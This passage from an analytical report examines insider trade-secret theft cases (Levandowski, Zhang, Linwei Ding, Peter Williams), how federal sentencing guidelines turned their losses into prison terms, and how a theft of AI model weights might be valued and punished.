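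The files may have added little to the price of Otto, and if they added nothing, Levandowski took a serious risk for no gain. He was talking about Uber's interest months before he downloaded anything, and Uber could lawfully have hired him for his skills. But Uber had set demanding milestones, and Google's designs might have helped him reach them. Either way, his case is evidence against the idea that very well-paid people are hard to tempt because they already have enough.

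### Who paid Google

Levandowski claimed to have less than $100 million in assets, as Ricker reported for The Verge, so he could not have paid the judgment himself. He was relying on an indemnity, a promise to cover his legal liabilities, obtained the day he and Uber signed the agreement to sell Otto. One clause covered "Pre-Signing Bad Acts", including fraud and trade-secret theft, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber's Contract With Notorious Employee Apparently Included Bad Behavior Clause* (2017). In a complaint by his law firm, Keller Benvenutti Kim, Levandowski claimed the indemnity extended to legal fees and any award Google might win. He also said Uber had paid for and controlled his defence for nearly three years.

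Uber then refused to pay the award. FreightWaves' *Uber, judge skeptical of Levandowski's tactics to protect wealth from creditors* put the refusal after his guilty plea, but Uber said in a court filing, which is better evidence on the date, that it had cancelled the indemnity several months before the bankruptcy because it was "procured by his fraud". The plea did give Uber another argument, since the company could now cite his admission as proof that he had lied to it (BNN Bloomberg, 2020). Pleading guilty to one count therefore put at risk a promise that might have been worth $179 million to him, a much bigger danger than 18 months in prison.

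Levandowski sued Uber, and the two sides settled with Google in February 2022, four days before a trial on the indemnity was due to start. Keller and Silveira (2022), in *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)*, set out the terms:

- Uber would pay Google directly, in an amount that the parties kept secret.
- Uber would pay another $2 million towards Levandowski's other debts.
- Levandowski would owe Google between $25 million and $30 million, mostly from the sale of his assets.

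Bankruptcy normally cancels unpaid debts, but under the *Settlement Agreement* (2022) it would not cancel this one. Levandowski had to put nearly all his investments into a trust for his creditors but could keep at least $1 million in a retirement account. Uber had paid Google by 20 May 2022, according to the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Appeals* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

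Levandowski's share was 14% to 17% of the original judgment. If Google recovered the whole $179 million, Uber's share was roughly $150 million, but Google may have accepted less. Uber probably bore most of the civil penalty, but only after Levandowski had gone bankrupt and spent two years fighting to make it pay.

### Why Uber took the risk

Uber was preparing for a lawsuit before it bought Levandowski's company. Two days after he left Google, people at Uber exchanged emails about the purchase that referred to a joint legal defence with him. By March 2016, Uber had asked Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to examine his files and devices. Levandowski later tried to prevent Waymo from obtaining the results of that investigation and lost every argument on appeal, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2018) recounts.

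Alsup concluded in 2017 that Uber "likely knew or at least should have known" that Levandowski still had Google's files. One manager who followed him from Waymo had signed letters promising not to bring confidential material, but Uber produced no such letter for Levandowski, nor any rule keeping him away from its lidar designs. Alsup thought it possible that Uber had knowingly let him keep the files accessible, as long as they stayed on his own devices. His finding was preliminary and based on incomplete evidence. Uber searched its servers and found none of the files, although Waymo disputed how thorough the searches were. Gizmodo reported that Uber and Levandowski always denied using Waymo's secrets.

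An indemnity has innocent uses. A company that hires from a rival may expect a lawsuit even if nobody took anything, and Levandowski's complaint mentions threats against him by Google's co-founder Larry Page. But an indemnity that covers past theft also changes the insider's calculation. If the buyer covers a share *c* of the damages, theft pays when

gain > *p* × (prison + fines + (1 − *c*) × damages + lost career)

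With damages of $179 million and a 30% chance of having to pay them, the insider's expected cost is about $54 million. If the buyer covers 85%, it falls to about $8 million. The buyer can also remove much of the career term by giving the insider a job. But the buyer can't serve the insider's prison sentence, so when the buyer is rich, prison may be the only part of the penalty that still falls fully on the insider. This is a reason to take the low prison sentences in such cases seriously, even when the damages are very large. As Levandowski discovered, though, the share the buyer covers, *c*, is only a promise, and the buyer has good reason to break it once the insider becomes an embarrassment.

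The sums were small relative to Uber's value. If 0.34% of its shares was worth $244.8 million, the whole company was worth about $72 billion. Uber's total expense was about $411 million, or under 0.6% of that value, counting the shares, about $10 million that Uber paid Google on Ron's behalf, the $2 million for Levandowski's other debts, and $154 million as a high guess at the secret payment. Otto cost a little under 1% of Uber's value. An executive who thought self-driving cars would determine Uber's future could reasonably have accepted those costs in advance.

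The gamble failed for reasons other than the penalty. Uber lost its star engineer and, in December 2020, sold its self-driving unit. But a penalty that a buyer can absorb so easily will do little to deter the next buyer, particularly one that expects to gain more from AI than Uber expected from cars.

### Xiaolang Zhang

Xiaolang Zhang worked on Project Titan, Apple's secret attempt to build a car. He resigned in April 2018, after parental leave during which he visited China. *Former Apple engineer pleads guilty to stealing self-driving car trade secrets* (JURIST, 2022) reports that he told Apple his mother was ill and he needed to be closer to her in China. He was in fact preparing to work for XPeng, a Chinese electric-car company. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) reports that he had allegedly moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's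 computer. The charge concerned a 25-page document with drawings of a circuit board for a self-driving car.

Zhang pleaded guilty in August 2022 to one count of trade-secret theft, and in February 2024 Judge Edward Davila sentenced him to 120 days in prison, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024) reports. Prosecutors had asked for one year, and the maximum was ten years. Davila also ordered three years of supervised release and $146,984 in restitution, according to MacDailyNews' *Former Apple engineer who stole Project Titan trade secrets sentenced* (2024).

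If a year in prison is valued at $500,000, Zhang's prison term and restitution together cost him about $311,000. A senior engineer could make that up with a few years at a better-paid job, even if he were certain to be caught, provided he still had the job afterwards. Nearly six years also passed between Zhang's resignation and his sentence, and people tend to give less weight to penalties that far away.

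Zhang's case fits the premise about penalties much better than Levandowski's. Apple had no $120 million bonus to reclaim from him, so the mild criminal sentence was most of what he faced from the courts. He was leaving for a Chinese firm, but his sentence was no heavier than Levandowski's. Prosecutors obtained a conviction for ordinary trade-secret theft, not economic espionage. The comparison is rough because the two men took different secrets and judges base sentences partly on the value of the loss.

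### How Google found out

Google did not react when Levandowski downloaded 14,000 files, even though it kept a regularly audited list of the people allowed to access them. Waymo grew suspicious only in the summer of 2016, because many of its employees were leaving to join him. A Google security engineer found the download in about October, ten months after it happened. In December, one of Waymo's suppliers mistakenly emailed a Waymo employee drawings of a circuit board for Uber, which Waymo said closely resembled its own.

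Levandowski drew attention by hiring his old colleagues and selling his company for a sum that made the news. An engineer who left alone for a quiet job abroad, or who stayed at Google and passed on a few documents a month, would have given Waymo much less reason to look. The engineer who stayed would be closer to the spy described in the 2021 argument. Levandowski and Zhang each took files with them when changing jobs, and neither was a paid agent inside his old company.

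These cases show that engineers with good careers at rich companies were stealing files on their way to rivals well before the present AI boom. Because both men were caught, the cases are no guide to how often others did the same and escaped. How often thieves are caught matters more than either sentence. The expected penalty would be about $156,000 if half of all engineers who did what Zhang did received his punishment, but only about $6,000 if one in fifty did.

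## Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding took plans for the supercomputers on which Google trains its AI models while he was setting up an AI company in China. This makes his case closer to the kind of theft the 2021 argument is about than the cases of Levandowski and Zhang, who took designs for cars. Prosecutors charged him with economic espionage for China's benefit. A jury convicted him, but a judge overturned the espionage half of the verdict and, in September 2026, sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

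### The uploads and the two start-ups

Ding came to the United States in 2010 to study for a master's degree and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Google hired him in 2019 to write software for its data centres, which gave him access to confidential designs. He began copying them on 21 May 2022. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he pasted material from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's system for spotting leaks missed the uploads, and he continued until 2 May 2023.

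Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated only 105 of the documents as trade secrets, and none of those covered model weights. The 105 documents covered Google's tensor processing units (the chips it designs for AI), the machines it builds with these and with the graphics chips it buys, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

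Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The software is easier to exploit than the chip designs because a start-up could apply Google's methods to chips bought from another company.

In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a Chinese startup developing software to speed up AI training. The emails showed that the chief executive had offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. Potential investors were told that he owned 20% of the company, according to the US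 Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted it that year, and Ding agreed to give an affiliate of the programme 7% of the company in return for investment. On 24 November he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. In a document from the same week, Zhisuan described its team's experience with Google's platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding still worked at Google and had not told it about either company.

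Money was clearly a motive for Ding, but nobody seems to have bribed him. Like Levandowski and Zhang, he stole while planning to take a new job or start his own company. Once he had founded Zhisuan, he was both the insider with access to the secrets and the person who stood to profit from them.

### How Google caught him

In December 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China, and Google noticed. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the roughly one thousand files he had uploaded earlier. That month he also downloaded the stolen secrets to his personal computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned.

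On 29 December 2023, Google learned that Ding had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network history only after that, and found a year of uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days in December when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

Google had logged transfers like these all along, but nobody looked at Ding's until 19 months after his first upload. The logs made the theft fairly easy to prove once Google suspected him, which it did because of his own carelessness. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree" with the technology. As in Levandowski's case, a more discreet thief might well have avoided being caught.

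### Fourteen counts, then seven

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced these with fourteen counts, charging him with both theft and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. The new charges raised his theoretical maximum sentence from 40 years to 175.

The trial took place in San Francisco in January 2026. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could read the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer Grant Fondo telling the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." The jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. In the US Department of Justice's *Former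 Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related charges of economic espionage.

Judge Vince Chhabria left Ding's theft convictions in place. In June 2026 he wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts.

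### What prosecutors had to prove about China

Economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. Someone who cares only about money can therefore still be guilty if he knows that one of them will benefit.

A theft can be charged as espionage even if no government was involved. Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges because no state had sponsored or coordinated what he did, but Chhabria refused, according to Courthouse News. In the same June 2025 ruling, however, Chhabria wrote that the idea of Ding trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", as quoted in Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024).

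The thief must also have had that intention or knowledge when he committed the theft, and this is where the case failed. Prosecutors had dated every count between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. Their main evidence about the Chinese government came from later in 2023:

- By September or October, Ding was planning to work with state-controlled bodies. Prosecutors told the jury about two of them, which he hoped to help with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.
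- On 17 November he circulated a presentation that cited national policies encouraging AI.
- In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the schemes through which China offers salaries and research money to people who bring knowledge from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China's computing infrastructure match the international standard.
- An internal Zhisuan memo of 14 December described plans to serve government agencies and universities.

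Prosecutors argued that a jury could infer from Ding's later conduct that he had planned to work with the state as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was already complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

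According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), another reason Chhabria gave in the acquittal order was that he found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to officials. By late 2023 Ding had only formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which on this view is not necessarily an intent to help it.

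### Who was right?

The jury had reasonable grounds for its verdict. Thieves seldom write down their reasons, so jurors usually have to infer a thief's intent from his later actions. Ding copied designs for AI supercomputers, founded a company to build the same thing, and looked for customers in a country whose government had published a plan for high-performance computing in 2017. An engineer in that business would almost certainly have known that public bodies might become customers. Those that did would benefit by getting a better supercomputer sooner, even if they paid for it. The law also required Chhabria to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution.

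But prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what Ding knew or intended while he was uploading, and Zhisuan didn't exist for most of that period. Rongshu was an early-stage company, and prosecutors did not show that the state owned it. Ding's later appeals to national policy may also have been a sales pitch to investors. Chhabria described the scheme as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and someone that disorganised is less likely to have worked out in 2022 who his customers would be in late 2023. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, also thought that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of an intended foreign benefit.

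The judge's point about timing seems to me the stronger of his two reasons.

Someone who sells a stolen design to a ministry knows that the ministry will benefit, so the word "knowing" seems broad enough to cover him even if he only wants the money. If prosecutors had charged the December 2023 download as a separate theft, the talent-programme application would have dated from the same month as the crime, and the convictions might have stood. Ding's lawyers could still have argued that helping China's industry is different from helping its government.

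Prosecutors have proved the foreign benefit in other cases. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage. A conspiracy lasts as long as the agreement behind it, so a conspiracy charge can bring in evidence from a longer period. The charge also requires a partner who shares the criminal purpose, and it is unclear whether Ding had one.

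Prosecutors have an easier task in nuclear-secrets cases, because for Restricted Data they need only prove that the defendant had "reason to believe" a foreign nation would benefit. The laws on state secrets therefore differ from trade-secret law in what prosecutors must prove as well as in the maximum sentence. An insider who steals a company's secrets for a start-up that vaguely hopes to win government business has a fair chance of escaping the heavier charge.

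Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, which also reported that the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October 2026. Prosecutors could appeal the acquittal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but as of August the Justice Department had not said whether it would.

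### How the guidelines turn a loss into a sentence

Prosecutors wanted Ding to spend nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. His lawyers called the government's evidence speculative and asked for home confinement. The recommended range was zero to six months.

Federal judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines, a manual that converts the facts of a crime into an offence level and the level into a range of months. Judges must consider the range but don't have to follow it. Section 2B1.1 of the manual covers theft and fraud, including both trade-secret crimes. Under the November 2025 edition, which was in force when Chhabria sentenced Ding, the calculation runs as follows:

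1. Start at level 6.
2. Add levels for the loss. A loss of $6,500 or less adds nothing, more than $150,000 adds 10 levels, more than $9.5 million adds 20, and more than $550 million adds 30.
3. Add 2 levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States. If he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent, add 4 instead, and raise the result to 14 if it is still lower than that.
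4. Apply adjustments from other parts of the manual. Abusing a position of trust adds 2 levels, for example, and a clean record usually takes off 2. A guilty plea normally takes off 2 or 3 more, but Ding went to trial.
5. Look up the range for the final level.

The table applies these steps to a first offender who abused a position of trust. The column for little or no loss and no foreign benefit is a reconstruction of how the court could have reached a range of zero to six months. Other combinations give the same range.

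| Step | Little or no loss | Little or no loss, with foreign-government benefit | $10 million loss | $10 million loss, with foreign-government benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| Secrets going abroad, or foreign-government benefit | +2 | +4, then raised to 14 | +2 | +4 |
| Abuse of trust | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Clean record | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
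| Final level | 8 | 14 | 28 | 30 |
| Recommended range | 0–6 months | 15–21 months | 78–97 months | 97–121 months |

With a proven loss of $10 million, the sentencing range would have been about six and a half to eight years. The espionage convictions would have mattered much less, raising the bottom of the range from zero to 15 months if there was little loss, and by 19 months if the loss was $10 million.

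News reports of the sentencing give the range but not the judge's loss figure, though the range limits what that figure could have been. A first offender gets zero to six months only at offense level 8 or below. If a clean record took off 2 levels, the additions came to at most 4, and a loss above $40,000 would have added 6. Unless Chhabria made an unusual reduction, he attributed at most $40,000 of loss to the theft of 105 secret documents about Google's supercomputers. By comparison, Levandowski had accepted a loss figure of up to $1.5 million for a single progress report.

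Such a low figure is possible because the guidelines define loss as the larger of the financial harm that the theft foreseeably caused (actual loss) and the financial harm that the thief purposely tried to cause (intended loss). Google still had its designs, and there was little sign that a competitor had used them. Ding wanted to get rich in China, but that doesn't mean he intended to cause Google financial harm.

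A judge estimating the loss from a stolen trade secret may also consider what the secret cost to develop, which can greatly increase the estimate. If Google had spent $600 million on the designs (an invented figure) and the judge had counted all of it, Ding's level would have been 38 and his range about 20 to 24 years. Prosecutors' request for nearly six years would fit a loss between $3.5 million and $9.5 million with the adjustments in the table, though they may have reached it some other way.

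Chhabria ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution, which is calculated separately from loss. That amount would have added 10 levels if it had counted as loss. A likely explanation is that the money covered Google's costs in helping the investigation, which a victim can recover as restitution but the guidelines exclude from loss.

A company that catches a thief before he uses its secrets suffers little actual loss, so under this method the thief can expect a short sentence. Better security therefore makes punishment more likely but may also make it lighter, which complicates deterrence. For AI secrets, the gap between the sentence and the value of what was stolen could be large, because a training method may be worth a great deal to a foreign government long before anyone can show what the theft cost its owner.

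### A day less than a year

Chhabria thought the recommended range was too low. On 1 September 2026 he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, nearly double the top of the range, followed by two years of supervised release. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", although twelve days earlier he had described it as disorganised and feeble. He may have thought Ding was more capable of copying the files than of using them.

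Ding's lawyers argued that the publicity and the damage to his life were enough to deter others. They said he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that Zhisuan was defunct, and that he might be deported. He was also the main carer for his eight-year-old son. Chhabria answered that a sentence without prison was "hard to swallow", whether he considered the seriousness of the crime, the need to deter others or the need to deter Ding himself.

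Reports of the hearing do not explain why Ding's sentence was a day short of a year, but immigration law may be the reason. A theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes it much harder for a permanent resident to fight deportation. However, federal prisoners can earn the usual time off for good behaviour only on sentences longer than a year, so Ding could spend more time in prison than somebody sentenced to a year and a day.

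Reports also disagree about the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put it at $2,500, while Mint and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* both gave $25,000, relying on the broadcaster KQED. Only the lower figure falls within the $2,000 to $20,000 range that the guidelines recommend at level 8, but Chhabria exceeded the recommended prison term and could have done the same with the fine.

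The fine is a small part of what Ding lost. If a year in prison is valued at $500,000, an invented figure, his sentence, restitution and fine total about $700,000. That is more than twice the figure for Zhang, less than half the figure for Levandowski's criminal sentence, and about four times the annual salary Rongshu offered Ding. His prison term was much shorter than Peter Williams's under the same statute for selling a defence contractor's hacking tools.

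If a ruined career costs another $1 million, as in the earlier example, Ding's total loss was about $1.7 million. If he had expected Google's files to earn him an extra $1 million from Zhisuan, the theft would have been worth the risk as long as his chance of punishment was below about 59%. Under the sentence prosecutors wanted, that threshold would have been about 24%. The longer sentence would therefore have deterred only someone who put the risk between those two figures. Ding copied files for nearly a year without anyone at Google stopping him, and he may well have thought his chance of being caught was below 24%.

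## Peter Williams and the sale of a defence contractor's hacking tools

Peter Williams broke the same trade-secret statute as Linwei Ding, and his sentence was more than seven times as long. His case also fits the prediction in the 2021 argument, unlike those of Levandowski, Zhang and Ding. They took files for a new job or company, whereas Williams stayed in his job for more than three years and sold his employer's secrets to an outside buyer.

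Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant looks for unknown flaws in software and writes exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to break into devices. It does this work for the intelligence agencies of the United States and its close allies. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025).

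### Salary and sales

Trenchant paid Williams well. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, based largely on court documents, reports that he earned more than $775,000 in 2024 and more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025.

In April 2022 Williams wrote under a false name to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that resells exploits to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Prosecutors said he chose it because it paid the highest prices. His first contract was for $240,000. In September 2023 the broker announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits, and that December Williams signed a contract for $2 million. His eight contracts came to about $4 million, but part of that depended on updates and support after each sale. He had received $1.3 million by the time the FBI caught him, according to *Former General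 Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia).

Williams spent over $715,000 on luxury holidays and put $300,000 towards a $1.5 million house. Prosecutors said he wanted "more money, a better lifestyle, bigger home and more jewels". His lawyer blamed exhaustion and stress, and his brother said he had felt under financial pressure as the family's only earner. Nobody suggested that he admired Russia or had been blackmailed. Williams earned $775,000 a year and evidently still felt short of money, so high salaries offer a company limited protection against theft.

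Operation Zero didn't have to recruit Williams. Approaching an insider is risky because the insider may report the buyer. A broker that advertises its prices can wait for sellers who have decided for themselves that the risk is worth taking.

### Selling during the investigation

In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had obtained some of its code. The company put Williams in charge of its internal investigation, and it later dismissed one of his subordinates, who denied taking anything. Williams knew the FBI was also investigating when he signed his eighth contract, for $500,000, in June 2025. He delivered the code days before agents interviewed him. He confessed on 6 August, when they confronted him with the evidence.

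Williams may have thought that supervising the company's inquiry made him unlikely to be caught, though his conduct looks reckless and his lawyer described the whole period as one of "extraordinarily poor judgment". The sentencing rules also gave him little reason to stop. He later estimated that two of the tools he had already sold were worth about $35 million. Under the guidelines' loss table, the recommended sentence next rises at $65 million, so an eighth sale would not have increased it unless that sale added about $30 million to the loss.

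As in the Toebbe case, the first warning came from the buyer's side. For two and a half years, Trenchant did not notice that anything was missing, and its inquiry then failed to identify the thief.

### How a $35 million loss led to 87 months

Prosecutors charged Williams with two counts of ordinary trade-secret theft, one covering seven secrets and the other an eighth, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025). He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025. On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, his house, and watches and jewellery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The two counts together carried a maximum sentence of 20 years.

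AliKhan imposed a sentence at the bottom of the recommended range, which was 87 to 108 months according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris exec pleads guilty to selling zero-day exploits to Russian broker*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years, the top of the range.

That range corresponds to level 29 for a first offender. A loss of $35 million accounts for 22 of those levels. The other 7 are the net result of the starting level of 6, the additions for sending secrets abroad and abusing a position of trust, and the usual reduction for a guilty plea. This breakdown is a reconstruction. A clean record would normally have taken off 2 more levels, so something probably offset that, perhaps the 2 levels that the guidelines add for sophisticated concealment.

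The recommendations for the same theft could have been quite different, depending on which sum the judge treated as the loss. The other 7 levels are the same throughout the table.

| Possible measure of the loss | Amount | Levels added | Recommended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the broker had paid Williams | $1.3 million | 14 | 37–46 months |
| What the contracts promised him | About $4 million | 18 | 57–71 months |
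| The restitution he eventually had to pay | $11.3 million | 20 | 70–87 months |
| The loss he admitted | $35 million | 22 | 87–108 months |

With no loss, the sentencing range would have been somewhere between zero and 14 months, depending on what explains the 2 missing levels. The loss figure therefore accounted for most of the range, but the public evidence for it is thin and appears to come from Williams himself. In a voluntary interview before he confessed, he told FBI agents that he thought two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million, and he later admitted a loss of that size when he pleaded guilty. Trenchant and L3Harris gave the court their own evidence under seal. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams's lawyer complained of receiving a summary of the losses only the day before the hearing.

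A judge doesn't have to accept a loss figure that both sides have agreed on. An appeal ruling published by FindLaw quotes an earlier decision that the court "must find the loss amount as a fact at sentencing". But in practice, a defendant who has admitted a figure in his plea has little room to dispute it. AliKhan later ordered Williams to pay the two companies $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he already had to pay, far less than the $35 million that prosecutors wanted, Zero Day reports. Restitution and loss are calculated separately, so the lower sum doesn't prove that the higher one was wrong. If she had used the lower sum for both, 87 months would have been the top of his sentencing range instead of the bottom.

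The completed sales made a large loss believable. Ding's copying did not damage Google's supercomputers, but selling an exploit can reduce its value, which depends partly on few people having it. Once a broker resells the exploit, the software's maker is more likely to find and fix the flaw, and the exploit may then stop working for everyone, including Trenchant's customers.

### Russia and the military use of the tools

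The buyer's ties to Russia had less effect on the recommended range than one might expect. Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage, and Williams's lawyer said they had no evidence that he knew or intended that the broker would resell the tools to a foreign government. The lawyer added that if prosecutors believed Williams knew the tools would go to the Russian government, "this case would involve different, more serious, charges".

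The claim that Williams didn't know is hard to believe, since the broker openly advertised that it sold to the Russian government. But the broker also had commercial customers, and prosecutors would have needed to prove what he knew about the likely buyers of these particular tools. Ding's acquittal six months later suggests they had reason to be cautious. They may also have preferred a quick guilty plea to a trial about secret software. An espionage conviction would probably have added only 2 levels, raising the sentencing range to 108 to 135 months.

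The military use of the tools mainly affected how seriously Judge AliKhan took the crime. The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026) reports that prosecutors told her buyers could use the tools against "any manner of victim, civilian or military around the world". AliKhan said that stealing from a company that sells such software to governments "necessarily implicates national security". She still gave Williams a sentence at the bottom of the range, and might have gone below it without the Russian buyer and the government customers.

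### Was it worth the risk?

If a year in prison costs $500,000, the invented figure from the earlier example, Williams's 87 months cost him about $3.6 million. That is nearly three times what he had received but slightly less than the $4 million his contracts promised. Adding $1 million for a ruined career brings the total to about $4.6 million. On those figures, the full $4 million would have been worth the risk if his chance of punishment was below about 86%.

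Restitution adds another $11.3 million to the total, which lowers the threshold to about 25%. But Williams is unlikely ever to have that much money, and a debt that a person can't pay deters less than its size suggests. The true threshold therefore lies somewhere between the two figures. He also had no equivalent of Levandowski's indemnity from Uber, and a broker in Russia, now under US sanctions, is unlikely to offer one.

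Williams's case weakens the premise that private-sector spies face only mild penalties. His employer was a private company, prosecutors used the ordinary statute, and he received a longer sentence than Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst who sold classified information. The case also gives the premise about money its clearest support so far, because $1.3 million over three years was enough to buy Williams's help even though seven years in prison was a realistic prospect.

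### Pricing a stolen model

If an engineer sold an AI company's model weights to a similar broker, prosecutors could probably prove trade-secret theft, provided the company had guarded the weights properly and sold access to the model. To reach Williams's sentencing range, they would also have to show a loss of more than $25 million or get the engineer to admit one. A judge needs only a reasonable estimate of the loss, but there is often no market price to start from because AI companies usually sell access to their best models, not the weights.

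The broker's payment would be the easiest measure of the loss to prove, but it would probably be much too low. Operation Zero agreed to pay about $4 million for eight tools, although Williams thought two of them were worth $35 million to Trenchant. An insider's price depends on how badly he wants the money and how much risk he sees, which have little to do with what the owner loses. The sentencing guidelines also allow courts to use a thief's gain only when there was a loss but its size can't reasonably be determined.

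Development cost would give a much larger number, and a judge may consider it. The company would have records of its spending, though the two sides could argue about whether to count only the final training run or also the failed experiments, the data and the researchers' salaries. The defence would reply that the company still has its model and so hasn't lost the money it spent. That argument is strong if the FBI recovered the weights before anybody used them.

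A judge could instead measure how much the theft reduced the weights' value to the company. This comes closest to the guidelines' definition of loss, but a copied model, unlike a stolen exploit, keeps working for its owner. Prosecutors would need evidence that a rival had used the copy to take customers, or soon would have. If a foreign army secretly ran the stolen model on its own computers, the company might not lose any customers, so the loss could be close to zero in the case where the harm to national security was greatest.

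The date of the valuation also matters. At the rate the RAND study reported for language models, the computing power needed to match a given model falls to about an eighth in two years. Nearly four years passed between Williams's first sale and his sentence. A defence lawyer would probably point out how cheaply the company could train an equivalent model by the time of sentencing, while prosecutors would insist on the stolen model's value on the day of the theft.

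Even a very high valuation might not lead to a very long sentence, because the maximum is ten years per count and a single sale of one set of weights may support only one count. With the invented $600 million development cost from the Ding example and the same 7 levels from other factors as Williams, the recommended range would be about 17 to 22 years. With those 7 levels and one count, the ten-year maximum would be below the recommended range for any loss above $150 million. A thief who sold weights worth $10 billion would face the same ten years as one who sold weights worth $200 million. Prosecutors could try to add counts if the thief also took the model's code or training methods.

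### Between a company and the state

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the FBI called Trenchant a "cleared defense contractor", a firm that the government has approved for classified work. Trenchant sold governments products meant for spying and military operations, so prosecutors didn't have to explain to the judge why a sale to a Russian broker was dangerous. They would have to explain the danger if the stolen product were a general-purpose AI model that millions of people use for office work, unless the company also supplied it to the armed forces.

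Trenchant also had help from the government that an AI company might not get. The FBI discovered the leak, and the intelligence community wrote its own statement for the judge about the harm. AliKhan closed part of the sentencing hearing so people could discuss these matters freely. An AI company that had to prove its losses in open court might claim smaller losses to avoid telling competitors what its models cost and how it uses them.

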